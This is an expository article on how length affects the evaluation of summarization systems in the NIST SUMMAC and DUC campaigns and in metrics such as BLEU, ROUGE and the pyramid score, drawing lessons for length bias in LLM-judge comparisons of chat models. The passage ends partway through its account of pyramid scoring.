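# Length limits in summarization evaluation campaigns and what they teach about comparing aligned language models

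## Why length distorts comparisons of texts

Automatic summarization programs condense one or more documents into a short text. Researchers compare these programs in public evaluation campaigns, the best known of which are run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Aligned language models, the chat models that developers train on human feedback to follow instructions and answer questions, are now compared in a similar way. Both kinds of evaluation involve judging which of two texts is better, but without a length limit, two systems rarely write the same amount. The longer text can score higher because it contains more, even if the system that wrote it is no better at choosing what to include. The summarization campaigns encountered this problem about twenty years before the chat leaderboards did.

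### The NIST campaigns and how they scored a summary

NIST began the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC) in 2001. Its *DUC 2007 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures* gives the aim as advancing summarization and letting researchers take part in large-scale experiments. *DUC in context*, a retrospective on the first six years, traces the series to a roadmap that a group of summarization researchers contributed to in 2000. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was the first sponsor, and participation grew from 15 research groups to over three dozen. The last DUC took place in 2007. In 2008 the series became a track of the new Text Analysis Conference (TAC), according to the DUC home page, NIST's *Document Understanding Conferences* (2002, since updated). NIST's *TAC 2008 Preface* counts 65 teams from 20 countries across that first year's three tracks.

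Both were shared tasks, in which many teams run their systems on the same data and one organiser scores all the results. NIST was the organiser, so it could impose a rule on every team before any of them produced summaries.

In DUC's early years the main score was coverage. Nenkova (2005) describes the procedure in *Automatic Text Summarization of Newswire*. A person writes a summary of the documents, called the reference summary. (NIST called it a "model summary", which has nothing to do with language models.) The reference is split into clauses, and for each clause an assessor decides how much of its meaning the system's summary expresses. Assessors used a five-point scale in 2001 and a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 in later years. The coverage score is the average over all the clauses. ROUGE, a family of automatic scores that count the word sequences a summary shares with its references,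 was later used for a similar purpose without an assessor.

The assessor goes through the reference clause by clause, but doesn't go through the system's summary the same way. An extra sentence in the summary can therefore raise the coverage score but can't lower it. The 2001 campaign asked for summaries at four different lengths, and Nenkova found that, as expected, coverage rose significantly with length. She warned that anyone comparing coverage scores should control for length.

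*DUC in context* distinguishes intrinsic evaluation, which grades the summary directly, from extrinsic evaluation, which measures how well the summary helps somebody do a task. Extrinsic evaluation might have limited the distortion from length by itself, because when the task is timed, a long summary uses up more of that time to read. The roadmap called for intrinsic evaluation first and extrinsic evaluation later, and coverage, an intrinsic measure, does not penalize reading time.

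### Two answers and one judge

Chat models answer open-ended requests, for which nobody has a reference text that covers all the good answers. Evaluators therefore usually run a preference evaluation, in which a judge compares two answers to the same request and picks the one it prefers. The judge may be a person or, more cheaply, another language model (an LLM judge).

AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, compares a model's answers to a fixed list of 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, which was OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo when *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) described it. For each instruction, a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo reads both answers and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities, as a percentage. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the two models turns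 a win rate of 30% into 70%.

This set-up has no list of what a good answer should contain. If the judge favors long answers, for good reasons or bad ones, that preference directly affects the win rate.

### Ten facts

The standard vocabulary for scoring content comes from document search. The textbook chapter *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009) defines recall as the fraction of the relevant documents that a search retrieves, and precision as the fraction of the retrieved documents that are relevant. Put facts in place of documents. Recall is then the share of the reference's facts that turn up in the summary, and precision is the share of the summary's facts that also stand in the reference. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

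F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Returning more documents never lowers a search's recall, and returning the whole collection guarantees 100%. The chapter uses this example to explain why F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If one document in 10,000 is relevant, returning everything would score about 50% with an ordinary average but 0.02% with the harmonic mean.

Suppose a reference summary contains ten facts. System A writes 50 words and includes three of them, while System B writes 150 words and includes five.

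| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 50 | 150 |
| Reference facts found | 3 | 5 |
| Recall | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Reference facts per 100 words | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Precision, if each fact takes ten words | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| F1, if each fact takes ten words | 0.40 | 0.40 |

B has higher recall, but A has nearly twice as many matching facts per word. Calculating precision also requires the total number of facts in each summary, whether or not they match. The table is based on an assumed rate of one fact per ten words, which gives A five facts and B fifteen, and their F1 scores are then exactly equal. The tie depends on that rate. At 12.5 words per fact, B leads by 0.45 to 0.43, and at five words per fact, A leads by 0.30 to 0.25.

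Suppose system A writes a 50-word summary containing three of an article's ten important facts, and system B writes a 150-word summary containing five. B has higher recall and A has higher density, but neither score shows which system is better at selecting important content. Both summaries could come from the same program, one that ranks the article's sentences by importance and prints them in order, so that later sentences add fewer important facts. A could also be a far better program that would have included eight facts if given another 100 words. To find out, someone would have to run both systems at the same length.

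Recall rises with length even for a program with no skill in choosing what to include. In *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019) tested a program that picks sentences from a news article at random. As its summaries got longer, their ROUGE recall kept rising while their precision fell.

In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, a full-scale version of the ten-facts example, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) broke reference summaries of news articles into atomic facts and paid crowd workers to check which facts appeared in the output of twelve summarization systems. GSum's summaries averaged 77.6 words and included 44.5% of the facts, while GLOBAL's averaged 55.5 words and included 36.4%. GSum's recall is eight points higher, but GLOBAL has more recall per word, at about 0.66 percentage points against 0.57.

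Liu and colleagues also computed a normalised score, which reduces a summary's recall more the further the summary exceeds the reference's length. On that score, GSum's lead drops from eight points to 0.8. They set the penalty's strength to remove the correlation between score and length. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the wordier systems are not also better at selecting content, and the data cannot test this because each system has only one typical length.

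### Content or padding

So far, extra words have mattered only through the facts they add. But a judge may also prefer a longer text when the extra words add nothing. *Penalizing Length (2025)*, a study of automatic metrics for translation quality, calls this verbosity bias, a tendency to prefer longer outputs regardless of quality. It tests the metrics separately on texts that accumulate correct content and on texts that get wordier while the content stays the same.

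*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) similarly separated the effect of length from that of content in five LLM judges from 2024 and 2025. In 50 pairs of answers, one answer was an expansion of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should have called a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. OpenAI's GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter answers, at −0.12. In 25 other pairs, the short answer was a truncated copy of the long one that lacked real content, and all five judges picked the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time.

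All five judges reward real completeness, and three also reward padding. The evidence that any of them penalizes padding is thin, because a score of −0.12 on 50 pairs is a margin of only six verdicts.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, are more charitable to the judges. They split the quality a judge perceives into two parts. Desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, does not depend on length, while information mass grows with it. They measure information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how much unpredictable material the answer contains given the question. When they pasted three copies of GPT-4's answer together, tripling its length without adding information, its win rate against the original fell below 50%. Asking for a detailed answer raised the win rate and asking for a concise one lowered it.

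This shows that the judges don't just count words. They may still have a verbosity bias, because a fluent expansion doesn't look broken the way a text pasted three times does. Entropy is also a crude measure here, since filler in new wording presumably raises it too.

People show the same pattern. Liu and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate summaries without seeing the article, so they could not check whether the extra sentences mattered. Across the twelve systems, the average rating correlated with length at 0.833. Raters who had the article ranked the systems in almost the same order, and their ratings correlated with length at 0.875. When raters instead compared each summary with the reference, the correlation was −0.550. The preference for length among raters without the article may be partly sensible, since they might fairly guess that more detail is more useful, but it has nothing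 to do with how well a system chose what to include from the article.

### What kind of variable length is

Statisticians distinguish confounders, which influence both a cause and its effect, from mediators, through which the cause influences the effect. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) gives age as an example of a confounder. Age makes both Alzheimer's disease and death more likely, so a study of whether Alzheimer's raises mortality has to take age into account. The paper's example of a mediator is diet, because socioeconomic status influences what people eat, which in turn influences their heart health.

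When nobody asks for a particular length, a model writes at its default length. Length is then a mediator, because the model affects the length and the length affects the judge's preference. The length people want would be a confounder if those who want long essays mostly went to one model and those who want one-line replies mostly went to another. The length they want is set before either model writes anything, and it would affect both which model answers and what the judge sees.

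Correcting for length removes an error if length is a confounder, but if length is a mediator, the correction removes part of what the model actually did. If one model wins because it includes a worked example that its rival leaves out, the example adds words, so correcting for length will also remove some of the credit for the example. Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, or to answer in as much detail as possible, and compared the results with the same model's ordinary answers. The win rate was 22.9% for the concise version and 64.3% for the detailed one. Some of that difference must be due to content and some to padding, and the win rate alone does not separate them.

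Schuler and colleagues point out that statistical analysis generally cannot establish which kind of variable one is dealing with; the analyst has to know how the data came about. That is not hard in this case, but the field still uses the terms inconsistently. Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable mediator in their causal diagram and call it a confounder elsewhere in the same paper. Evaluators informally use "length confound" to mean a difference in score between two systems that comes from how much they wrote rather than how well. This usage is harmless as long as nobody infers a causal order from it.

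Most people want a fair comparison to measure the effect of the model with length held fixed, which is called the controlled direct effect. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* warns that if the cause (here, the model) and the mediator (length) interact, this effect differs at each level of the mediator. One system may beat another at 50 words and lose to it at 400, so a comparison at equal length has to specify the length.

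Medical researchers can deal with a confounder in the design of a study, by matching or restriction, or in the analysis, by stratification or adjustment, as D'Arrigo, Abd El Hafeez and colleagues (2024) explain in *Common mistakes in biostatistics*. Evaluators of text have tried similar approaches to length, along with a third that falls in between. A fixed budget sets the same length limit for every system before any of them write. A length term in the score lets each system choose its own length but rewards brevity or penalizes excess. A post hoc correction also lets systems choose their length, then adjusts for it statistically after the texts have been judged. The length-controlled win rate, for example, is the win rate that a fitted regression predicts for answers of equal length.

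## 1998 to 2003: target lengths and a bonus for brevity

In May 1998, three years before the first DUC, the US government's SUMMAC campaign evaluated sixteen summarization systems. Each team submitted two summaries of every document, one limited to 10% of the document's length and the other as long as the team liked (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999, *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation*).

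### Timing the readers

SUMMAC's two main tasks were extrinsic. They measured how quickly and accurately 51 professional information analysts worked with the summaries. In the ad hoc task, an analyst read a topic description and either a summary or the full text of a news article, without being told which, and decided whether the article was relevant to the topic. The organisers compared these decisions with existing relevance judgments based on the full articles and computed F1. In the categorization task, the systems summarized each article without knowing any topic, and an analyst then filed the article under one of five topics or under none.

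| Text the analyst read | Ad hoc: seconds per decision | Ad hoc: F1 | Categorization: seconds per decision | Categorization: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 58.9 | 0.67 | 43.1 | 0.50 |
| Summary of free length | 33.1 | 0.64 | 43.2 | 0.50 |
| Summary of at most 10% | 19.8 | 0.53 | 25.5 | 0.43 |

In the ad hoc task, the free-length summaries cut the time per decision by 44% and lowered F1 by 0.03, which is not statistically significant. The 10% summaries saved another 13 seconds but reduced F1 by another 0.11. Most of the loss in F1 came from analysts rejecting relevant articles, presumably because the summary had left out the part that mattered. These wrong rejections rose from 28% to 35% of all decisions.

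The categorization task had the opposite result. The free-length summaries saved no time, while the 10% summaries cut time by 41% and lowered F1 by 0.07. Mani and colleagues treat this loss as not significant, but their test was not very sensitive, since a difference had to reach 0.09 to count as significant.

Mani and colleagues write that free-length summaries in the ad hoc task were "as short as 17%" of the full text. NIST's *TIPSTER Text Summarization Evaluation Conference* (2000) omits "as short as" and gives 17% as if it were the typical length. Summaries from the two most accurate systems, one by Carnegie Group with Carnegie Mellon University and the other by Cornell with SabIR Research, averaged 25% and 30% of the full text.

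The organisers timed the analysts, and those extra words slowed them down. The Cornell system came second in accuracy, but analysts took significantly longer over its summaries than over those from three of its rivals. SUMMAC's smaller question-answering task did not measure time. Evaluators counted how many of a set of questions about the article a summary answered, with partial credit for incomplete answers, and the longest summaries, at 35% to 40% of the source, scored highest.

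The two length conditions also make it possible to check whether free length distorted the ranking. In the ad hoc task, F1 ranged from 0.56 to 0.72 at free length, and the top two systems scored significantly higher than the bottom one. At 10%, the range was 0.46 to 0.60, and no difference was significant. Even so, differences in length probably don't explain most of the differences in free-length scores, because the spread barely narrowed at 10%, the same system came first both times, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.9.

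NIST-style campaigns usually include baselines, which are deliberately simple programs to compare the real systems against. SUMMAC's baseline printed the first 10% of the article. In the ad hoc task it reached an F1 of 0.42, against 0.53 for the systems' 10% summaries, and the decision times did not differ significantly. Because both kinds of summary were held to the same length, the gap in F1 must come from the content they included.

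### Targets in words

The 2000 roadmap for DUC asked for summaries at specified levels of compression, both of single documents and of sets of documents. According to *DUC in context*, the organisers initially saw length as something users ought to be able to control. They also wanted to study how it affected the systems' performance. (Japan's NTCIR workshops began a parallel series of summarization tasks in the same year, with further rounds in 2002 and 2004 and about ten systems each time.)

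SUMMAC had limited summaries to a percentage of the source's length. Its articles ran from 300 to 2,700 words, so a 10% summary could be anywhere from 30 to 270 words long. DUC set its targets in words instead, which suits multi-document summarization better because 10% of a set of ten articles is about as long as one article.

For DUC 2001, ten retired information analysts each picked six sets of about ten documents and wrote the reference summaries. Harman and Over, in *The Effects of Human Variation in DUC Summarization Evaluation*, give the lengths as 100 words for each single document, and summaries of 400, 200, 100 and 50 words for each set. DUC 2002 had 17 groups and 60 new document sets, with shorter targets. Over and Liggett (2002), in *Introduction to DUC-2002*, list abstracts of 10, 50, 100 and 200 words. The 400-word target was kept only for extracts, which copy whole sentences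 from the source.

The DUC analysts in 2002 wrote the 200-word reference first, then cut and reworded it to half the size, and so on for the shorter lengths. Assessors compared a system's 50-word summary with a 50-word reference and its 200-word summary with a 200-word reference, so the reference grew with the summary. In the ten-facts example, the reference stays the same and a longer summary covers more of it.

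Longer summaries could still score better, because they cover more of the source and so are more likely to include whatever the reference's author picked. People also agree less about what belongs in a very short text. Harman and Over found that pairs of references written by different people for the same documents in 2001 shared 15% of their distinct words at 50 words and 20% at 200. A system could hardly have matched both references in 50 words for one set about crashes of US military aircraft. One person wrote that such crashes were more common than one might suspect and that investigations always followed, while another listed the aircraft types that had crashed, year by year.

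### What changed with the target and what did not

Scores generally fell as the target shrank, *DUC in context* reports, but the systems' relative performance hardly depended on it. Over and Liggett called the stability surprising. Nenkova gives the coverage scores behind it for the eight systems that summarized document sets in 2002:

| System | 50 words | 100 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
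| 19 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 28 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 26 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 29 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 24 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The average score rises from 0.16 at 50 words to 0.20 at 200. System 19 scores highest at every length, and the rank correlation between the 50-word and 200-word scores is about 0.87. But system 29, for example, beats system 20 by 0.04 at 50 words and loses to it by 0.04 at 200. Neither gap is among the differences Nenkova found significant, so the reversal may be noise, or system 29 may really do better at shorter lengths.

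Scores fell as the target length dropped from 200 words to 50, but not below that. The six systems that wrote 10-word headlines averaged 0.19 on them, compared with 0.16 at 50 words and 0.20 at 200. System 19 scored 0.39 on headlines, its best score at any length.

Even when the order of the systems was stable, the target length could change the conclusions, because short summaries gave noisier scores. Over and Liggett fitted a statistical model that explains each coverage score by the system and the document set, and the variance left unexplained was 0.006 at 200 words, 0.015 at 50 and 0.041 at 10. They warned that as the target size decreases it gets harder to tell whether systems really differ. One of the main questions of the campaign was whether the research systems were any better than baselines, such as a program that copies the opening of a news article. In the 2001 data, Nenkova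 found a significant difference between the two groups at 200 and 400 words but not at 50 or 100.

In each of these comparisons, all the systems had the same target length. The stability finding is therefore some evidence that choosing 100 words over 200 won't change the winner, but it doesn't support comparing one system's 50-word summaries with another's 200-word summaries. System 20 scored 0.21 at 200 words, the same as systems 26 and 28 scored at 50, although it trailed both at every shared length.

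NIST concluded that it could manage with fewer target lengths. Over and Liggett suggested the reduction, and in 2003 there were only two targets, 10 and 100 words (Over and Yen, 2004, *An Introduction to DUC-2004*).

### The bonus of 2002

A target is not the same as a limit. A system that stopped at 60 words when NIST had asked for 100 usually lost coverage, and one that ran over could gain some. Even NIST's own baselines, which never cut a sentence in half, ran up to 15 words over in 2002. The organisers responded by adding a length term to the score. Over and Liggett define it like this:

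length-adjusted coverage = 2/3 × coverage + 1/3 × brevity

Brevity is the unused share of the target, (target − actual length) / target, and it is zero for a summary that reaches or exceeds the target. With a target of 100 words and a coverage of 0.30, a summary that uses all 100 words scores 0.20, while one that uses 80 words has a brevity of 0.2 and scores 0.27.

Over and Liggett judged that the brevity adjustment seemed to work, because it rewarded shorter summaries. But the two systems they singled out in their slides as benefiting in the 100-word single-document task, numbers 17 and 30, had the lowest coverage of all the systems in Nenkova's table, at 0.08 and 0.06. The baseline that printed the first 100 words of the article had 0.37.

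This can happen because cutting ten words from a 100-word summary adds 0.1 to brevity and so 0.033 to the score. Coverage has to fall by 0.05 to cancel that gain. The systems' average coverage for 100-word summaries of document sets was about 0.17, or 0.017 for every ten words. On average, then, the coverage from ten words added about a third as much to the score as cutting them would.

An empty summary has a coverage of 0 and a brevity of 1, so it scores 0.33. A summary that uses the full 100 words needs a coverage of 0.50 to match that score. The best automatic system in the single-document task had a coverage of 0.39, and five of the ten people who wrote summaries for comparison also fell short of 0.50.

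This is hard to see from the weights, two thirds for coverage and one third for brevity, because the two quantities don't vary over the same range. Anyone can get a brevity of 0.9 by writing ten words, while no system reached a coverage of even 0.4.

The formula was also lenient toward long summaries. The brevity score could not fall below zero, so a 150-word summary received the same zero as a 100-word one and kept any coverage it gained from the extra 50 words.

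### Two systems with the same coverage

DUC 2003 had 21 participating groups and four tasks. One asked for 10-word headlines, and the other three for 100-word summaries of document sets that focused on an event, a viewpoint or a question. NIST again reported length-adjusted coverage for the three longer tasks. *MEAD ReDUCs* (Radev, Otterbacher and colleagues, 2003) says that the adjustment rewarded a summary shorter than the target and penalised it otherwise. The paper gives no formula, but the official results it reprints show that NIST can't have used the one from 2002.

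The baseline that copied the opening of a single article had a coverage of 0.16 in the event task and an adjusted score of 0.09. Under the 2002 formula, its adjusted score could not have been below two thirds of its coverage, or 0.11, which is one sign that a different formula was used.

The table also gives the spread of the scores for individual reference clauses. If NIST had added the bonus to the coverage score, as in 2002, that spread would have fallen by exactly a third for every system. In 2003 it instead shrank in about the same proportion as the average, to 81% for system 22 and to 58% for the baseline. The new adjustment therefore seems to have multiplied the coverage score. If so, a blank page could no longer earn points, because a summary with no coverage would score zero however short it was.

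Systems 22 and 26 in the event task show the adjustment's effect. *Performance of a Three-Stage System for Multi-Document Summarization* (Dunlavy, Conroy and colleagues, 2003) gives the coverage ranks below, which include 16 systems and two baselines.

| | System 22 | System 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-like units per summary | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| Units that matched part of the reference | 1.7 | 3.4 |
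| Units that matched none of it | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Mean coverage | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Rank by coverage | 10 | 9 |
| Length-adjusted coverage | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Rank by length-adjusted coverage | 4 | 12 |

Systems 22 and 26 conveyed the same share of the reference, but system 22 needed only two sentences and system 26 needed five. A third of system 26's sentences matched nothing in the reference. Most readers would prefer the shorter summary, and the adjustment for brevity moved system 22 up six places and system 26 down three.

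The number of sentences is a rough guide to length, since one newspaper sentence can run to 40 words and another to eight. The adjusted scores offer a second clue. System 26 kept about 65% of its coverage after the adjustment, as did several of the people who wrote summaries for comparison, so it probably wrote close to 100 words in short sentences. System 22 kept 81%, which suggests it wrote well under 100 words.

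As in the ten-facts example, the scores can't show what the shorter system would have done with more words. System 22's adjusted score is the same whether or not it had anything useful to add.

On the question task, the winner depended on the choice of score. Dunlavy and colleagues correctly reported that their system had the highest coverage of any participant, although one baseline narrowly beat it. Radev and colleagues, also correctly, reported that theirs had the best length-adjusted coverage. On that adjusted score, Dunlavy and colleagues' system dropped to fourth among the nine participants. Dunlavy and colleagues also tested whether the six highest coverage scores on this task differed by more than chance, and found no evidence that they did (p = 0.92). When systems are that close, a modest adjustment for length can reorder them, and the result depends on how heavily the organiser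 weights length.

### What a saved word is worth

Any bonus of this kind sets how much coverage a saved word is worth. In 2002 this value was explicit. With a 100-word target, saving one word counted as much as gaining half a percentage point of coverage, regardless of how many words the system had already cut or who the reader was.

SUMMAC had already produced evidence that the accuracy lost per second saved isn't constant. In the ad hoc task, replacing full articles with free-length summaries saved 26 seconds per decision and lowered F1 by 0.03. Saving another 13 seconds lowered F1 by a further 0.11, about seven times as much per second. In categorization, free-length summaries saved no time over full articles. An organiser could in principle have used measurements like these to set the weight for brevity separately for each task. Nothing in Over and Liggett's slides suggests that their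 weight of one third came from any such measurement, though they do concede that the right size of the boost depends on the application. An analyst with a thousand documents to get through has good reason to want shorter summaries, while somebody who has left room for 100 words on a page gains nothing from getting 60.

The bonus also gave teams a reason to change the length of their summaries. Suppose system 26 had cut its summaries until it kept 81% of its coverage, like system 22. It would have gained as long as its coverage stayed above about 0.18, even if it lost a fifth of its content. A bonus should encourage systems to get better at spotting sentences that match nothing, which can be cut without losing content. But a program that prints sentences in order of importance could have collected the bonus just by stopping sooner, without getting any better at this.

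Dunlavy and colleagues' program tended to pick long sentences, only two or three of which fit into 100 words. They therefore cut attributions, relative clauses and other material that seldom mattered, and used the space for further sentences from the ranking. They came third among the participants in coverage on the event task, but the adjustment gave them no credit for the cuts because the finished summary was no shorter. NIST moved towards their view the following year, when it abolished the bonus because "the space is there to be used" (NIST, *DUC 2004*, 2004).

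## 2002 to 2006: scoring formulas that account for length

NIST's bonus was one way to put length into a score. Between 2002 and 2006, researchers in machine translation, summarization and question answering came up with several others. Each formula contains an assumption about how long a good text should be, and a team that works out the assumption can usually exploit it.

### BLEU: a penalty for falling short

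Translations, like summaries, can be scored against texts people have written. BLEU, which a team at IBM published in 2002, counts the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that a machine translation shares with one or more human reference translations. It is a precision measure, so it divides that count by the number of n-grams in the machine's output.

In *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues explain why they didn't use recall. Suppose three people translate the same sentence as "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do". A machine that writes "I always invariably perpetually do" recalls more of the words in those translations than one that writes "I always do", but its translation is worse.

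Precision alone has the opposite weakness. One of the paper's examples is a machine that translates a whole sentence about the military and the Party as "of the". Both words appear in the references, and so does the pair, so the precision is perfect. BLEU therefore multiplies precision by a brevity penalty, BP:

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ to p₄ are the precisions for runs of one to four words, c is the total length of the system's output over the whole test set, and r is the total length of the references. When a sentence has several references, r includes only the one closest in length to the output. For "of the", the closest reference has 16 words, so the penalty on that sentence alone would be e^(1 − 16/2), or about 0.0009. A system that writes 90 words where the references have 100 gets a penalty of 0.895 and loses about a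 tenth of its score.

BLEU penalizes short output but has no separate penalty for long output, because extra words that match nothing already lower the precision. Together, the two effects make the reference length the best length for a translation with a fixed number of matches. If only single words are counted and a translation of c words has m matches, its precision times its penalty is (m/c) × e^(1 − r/c) up to the reference length r and m/c beyond it. This score rises until c = r and then falls. With a 100-word reference, fitting the same matches into 80 words instead of 100 raises the precision by a quarter, but multiplying by the penalty of 0.779 leaves the score about 3% lower.

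BLEU never rewards a system for being more concise than the reference. That is a fairly safe assumption in translation, where the source text determines what has to be said, but less so when the references differ in length. In *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms* (2008), Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues compare three ways of choosing the reference length r, all of which have drawbacks. With the closest reference, cutting a word can remove the penalty. If the references have 12 and 17 words, a 15-word translation is closer to 17 and has its score multiplied by 0.875, while a 14-word translation is closer to 12 and gets no penalty. NIST's version used the shortest reference, which is the most lenient choice and gets more lenient as references are added. With the average length, a translation identical to one of the references can fall short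 of a perfect score.

BLEU can be exploited mainly because it bases its length penalty on total lengths over the whole test set. A system can write too much for one sentence and too little for another without a length penalty for either. Papineni and colleagues chose this design deliberately, because a penalty on each sentence would have punished small deviations in short sentences harshly.

Chiang and colleagues encountered this with Arabic news reports and weblogs. They trained one translation system for each genre and a third on a mixture of the two. Each specialised system beat the mixed one on its own genre, but the mixed system scored a full BLEU point higher on the combined test set. The human translators had used about 1.3 English words per Arabic word for the news and 1.52 for the weblogs, while the mixed system used about 1.35 for both. Its extra words on the news, which was easier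 to translate, made up for the words missing from its weblog translations. In another experiment, on Chinese, they let a system delete whole sentences, and it dropped 8% to 10% of its input without a significant loss in BLEU.

Their fix was to count each sentence's length only up to the length of its reference, so that extra words in one sentence can't make up for missing words in another. This severely penalized the sentence-deleting system, and the average correlation with four kinds of human judgment rose from 0.67 to 0.72.

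### ROUGE: recall, with a cut-off

In *Automatic Evaluation of Summaries Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2003), Lin and Hovy tested whether a translation score would work for summaries. The answer wasn't obvious, because a summary has to leave out most of its source, and the source doesn't determine how much. They ran IBM's script unmodified on the summaries from DUC 2001 and compared its ranking of systems with the ranking by human coverage scores. With three references, the rank correlation was 0.82 for summaries of single documents and 0.70 for summaries of document sets.

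Precision was promising, but Lin and Hovy switched to recall because coverage, the score they wanted to imitate, is a kind of recall. They also argued that BLEU's penalty for short output was wrong for summaries, because a summary that conveys the same content in fewer words should get a bonus, as it did under NIST's length-adjusted coverage. They left a place for a brevity bonus in their formula but set it to 1 in every experiment, which turned it off.

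ROUGE, the package that grew out of this work, has no such term at all. Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), defines its basic score as follows:

ROUGE-N = n-grams in the references that the summary matches / all n-grams in the references

One of Lin's examples has the reference "police killed the gunman" and the candidate "police kill the gunman". Three of the four reference words match, so ROUGE-1, the score for single words, is 0.75. Suppose the candidate were instead "police kill the gunman who was killed". The three extra words add no information, but they include the missing word "killed", so ROUGE-1 rises to 1. Precision, by contrast, falls from 0.75 to 0.57, and F1 falls from 0.75 to 0.73.

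Some of the other scores in the package are weighted combinations of precision and recall. One is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. In DUC, Lin set the weight on recall so high that precision no longer affected the scores.

ROUGE recall, like coverage, never falls as a summary gets longer, so it has no ideal length. Using several references strengthens this effect, because a summary of normal length can't match all of them, while a longer one can cover more of each.

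ROUGE deals with this by cutting the summary before scoring it. *A Brief Introduction of the ROUGE Summary Evaluation Package* (Lin, 2005), the notes for that year's release, lists options to keep only the first n words or the first n bytes (roughly, characters) of a system's summary. With a four-word limit in the police example, the three added words are cut and the score returns to 0.75. According to the same notes, earlier versions reported only recall because DUC's rules already limited length. The new release added precision and an F-measure for cases where no limit is enforced, which became usual in later research.

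The cut-off prevents a system from gaining by exceeding the limit, but each unused word is still a missed chance to match the reference. The obvious strategy is to fill the allowance exactly and put the content most likely to match first. Under a limit in words, a team can also replace "the" and "of" with names and other nouns, because ROUGE-1 doesn't measure grammar. Lin gives the example "gunman the killed police", which reverses the reference "police killed the gunman" and still has a ROUGE-1 score of 1.

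### What the correlations with coverage show

Lin checked ROUGE against the human coverage scores from three years of DUC. For 100-word summaries of single documents, ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of words, had a correlation of 0.84 with coverage in 2001 and 0.99 in 2002, using one reference. For summaries of document sets, the agreement depended a good deal on the target length. These are the correlations for ROUGE-2 with all available references:

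| Target length | DUC 2001 | DUC 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 words | no such task | 0.82 |
| 50 words | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 100 words | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| 200 words | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 400 words | 0.88 | no such task |

The figure for 10 words comes from only six systems, so it may not mean much. Otherwise, agreement improves with length. This is probably partly because human scores are noisier for short summaries, as Over and Liggett had found. ROUGE also has fewer word pairs to count in a short summary.

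These correlations made ROUGE attractive, since Lin estimates that a manual evaluation on DUC's scale took more than 3,000 hours. But Lin calculated each correlation among systems aiming at the same length. A correlation of 0.93 at 200 words is good evidence that ROUGE can rank 200-word summaries, but not that it can compare a 50-word summary with a 200-word one. Coverage couldn't have exposed a problem with such comparisons, because it also favours longer summaries.

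Length also affected which n-grams worked best. Lin and Hovy had first averaged the scores for runs of one to four words, as BLEU does, and noticed that a summary with "United States of America" scored higher than one with "United States", although they thought a summarizer should prefer the shorter name. Scores based on single words, excluding very common ones, agreed better with the human ranking (0.88 to 0.99) than the average did (0.55 to 0.88). Scoring single words reduces the longer name's advantage but doesn't remove it, since "America" still counts as a match.

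### The pyramid score: the best total for a given size

Coverage and ROUGE treat everything in a reference as equally important. In *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries*, Passonneau and Nenkova (2003) thought this made the scores depend too much on who had written the reference. In DUC 2003, four people summarized a set of articles about a crisis at Philippine Airlines. With one summary as the reference, the other three had coverage scores of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.10. For articles about the Lockerbie bombing, the scores ran from 0.54 to 0.82. Passonneau and Nenkova doubted that people's skill varied so much.

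In *Looking for a Few Good Metrics* (2004), Lin disputed the wider criticism that the DUC scores were close to random. One of the ten summarizers had the highest score on eight of the nine topics on which NIST scored their work, which would be unlikely if the scores were close to random. But both sides agreed that one set of documents can have several good summaries that differ widely.

The pyramid method builds this variation into the score. Annotators identify content units in all the reference summaries, each a piece of information roughly the size of a clause or smaller. A unit's weight is the number of references that contain it. For Philippine Airlines, two units appeared in all four references (the airline had a debt of over $2 billion, and it shut down), six appeared in three, 12 in two and 15 in only one. The units form a pyramid when drawn in layers with the heaviest on top.

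An annotator then looks for these units in a system's summary and adds up their weights. The original score is:

pyramid score = total weight of the summary's units / highest total possible with the same number of units

The denominator is the total weight of the heaviest units in the pyramid, counting as many units as the summary contains. If a summary has six units, two each of weights 4, 3 and 2, its total weight is 18. If the six heaviest units in the pyramid are two of weight 4 and four of weight 3, the denominator is 20 and the score is 18/20, or 0.90.

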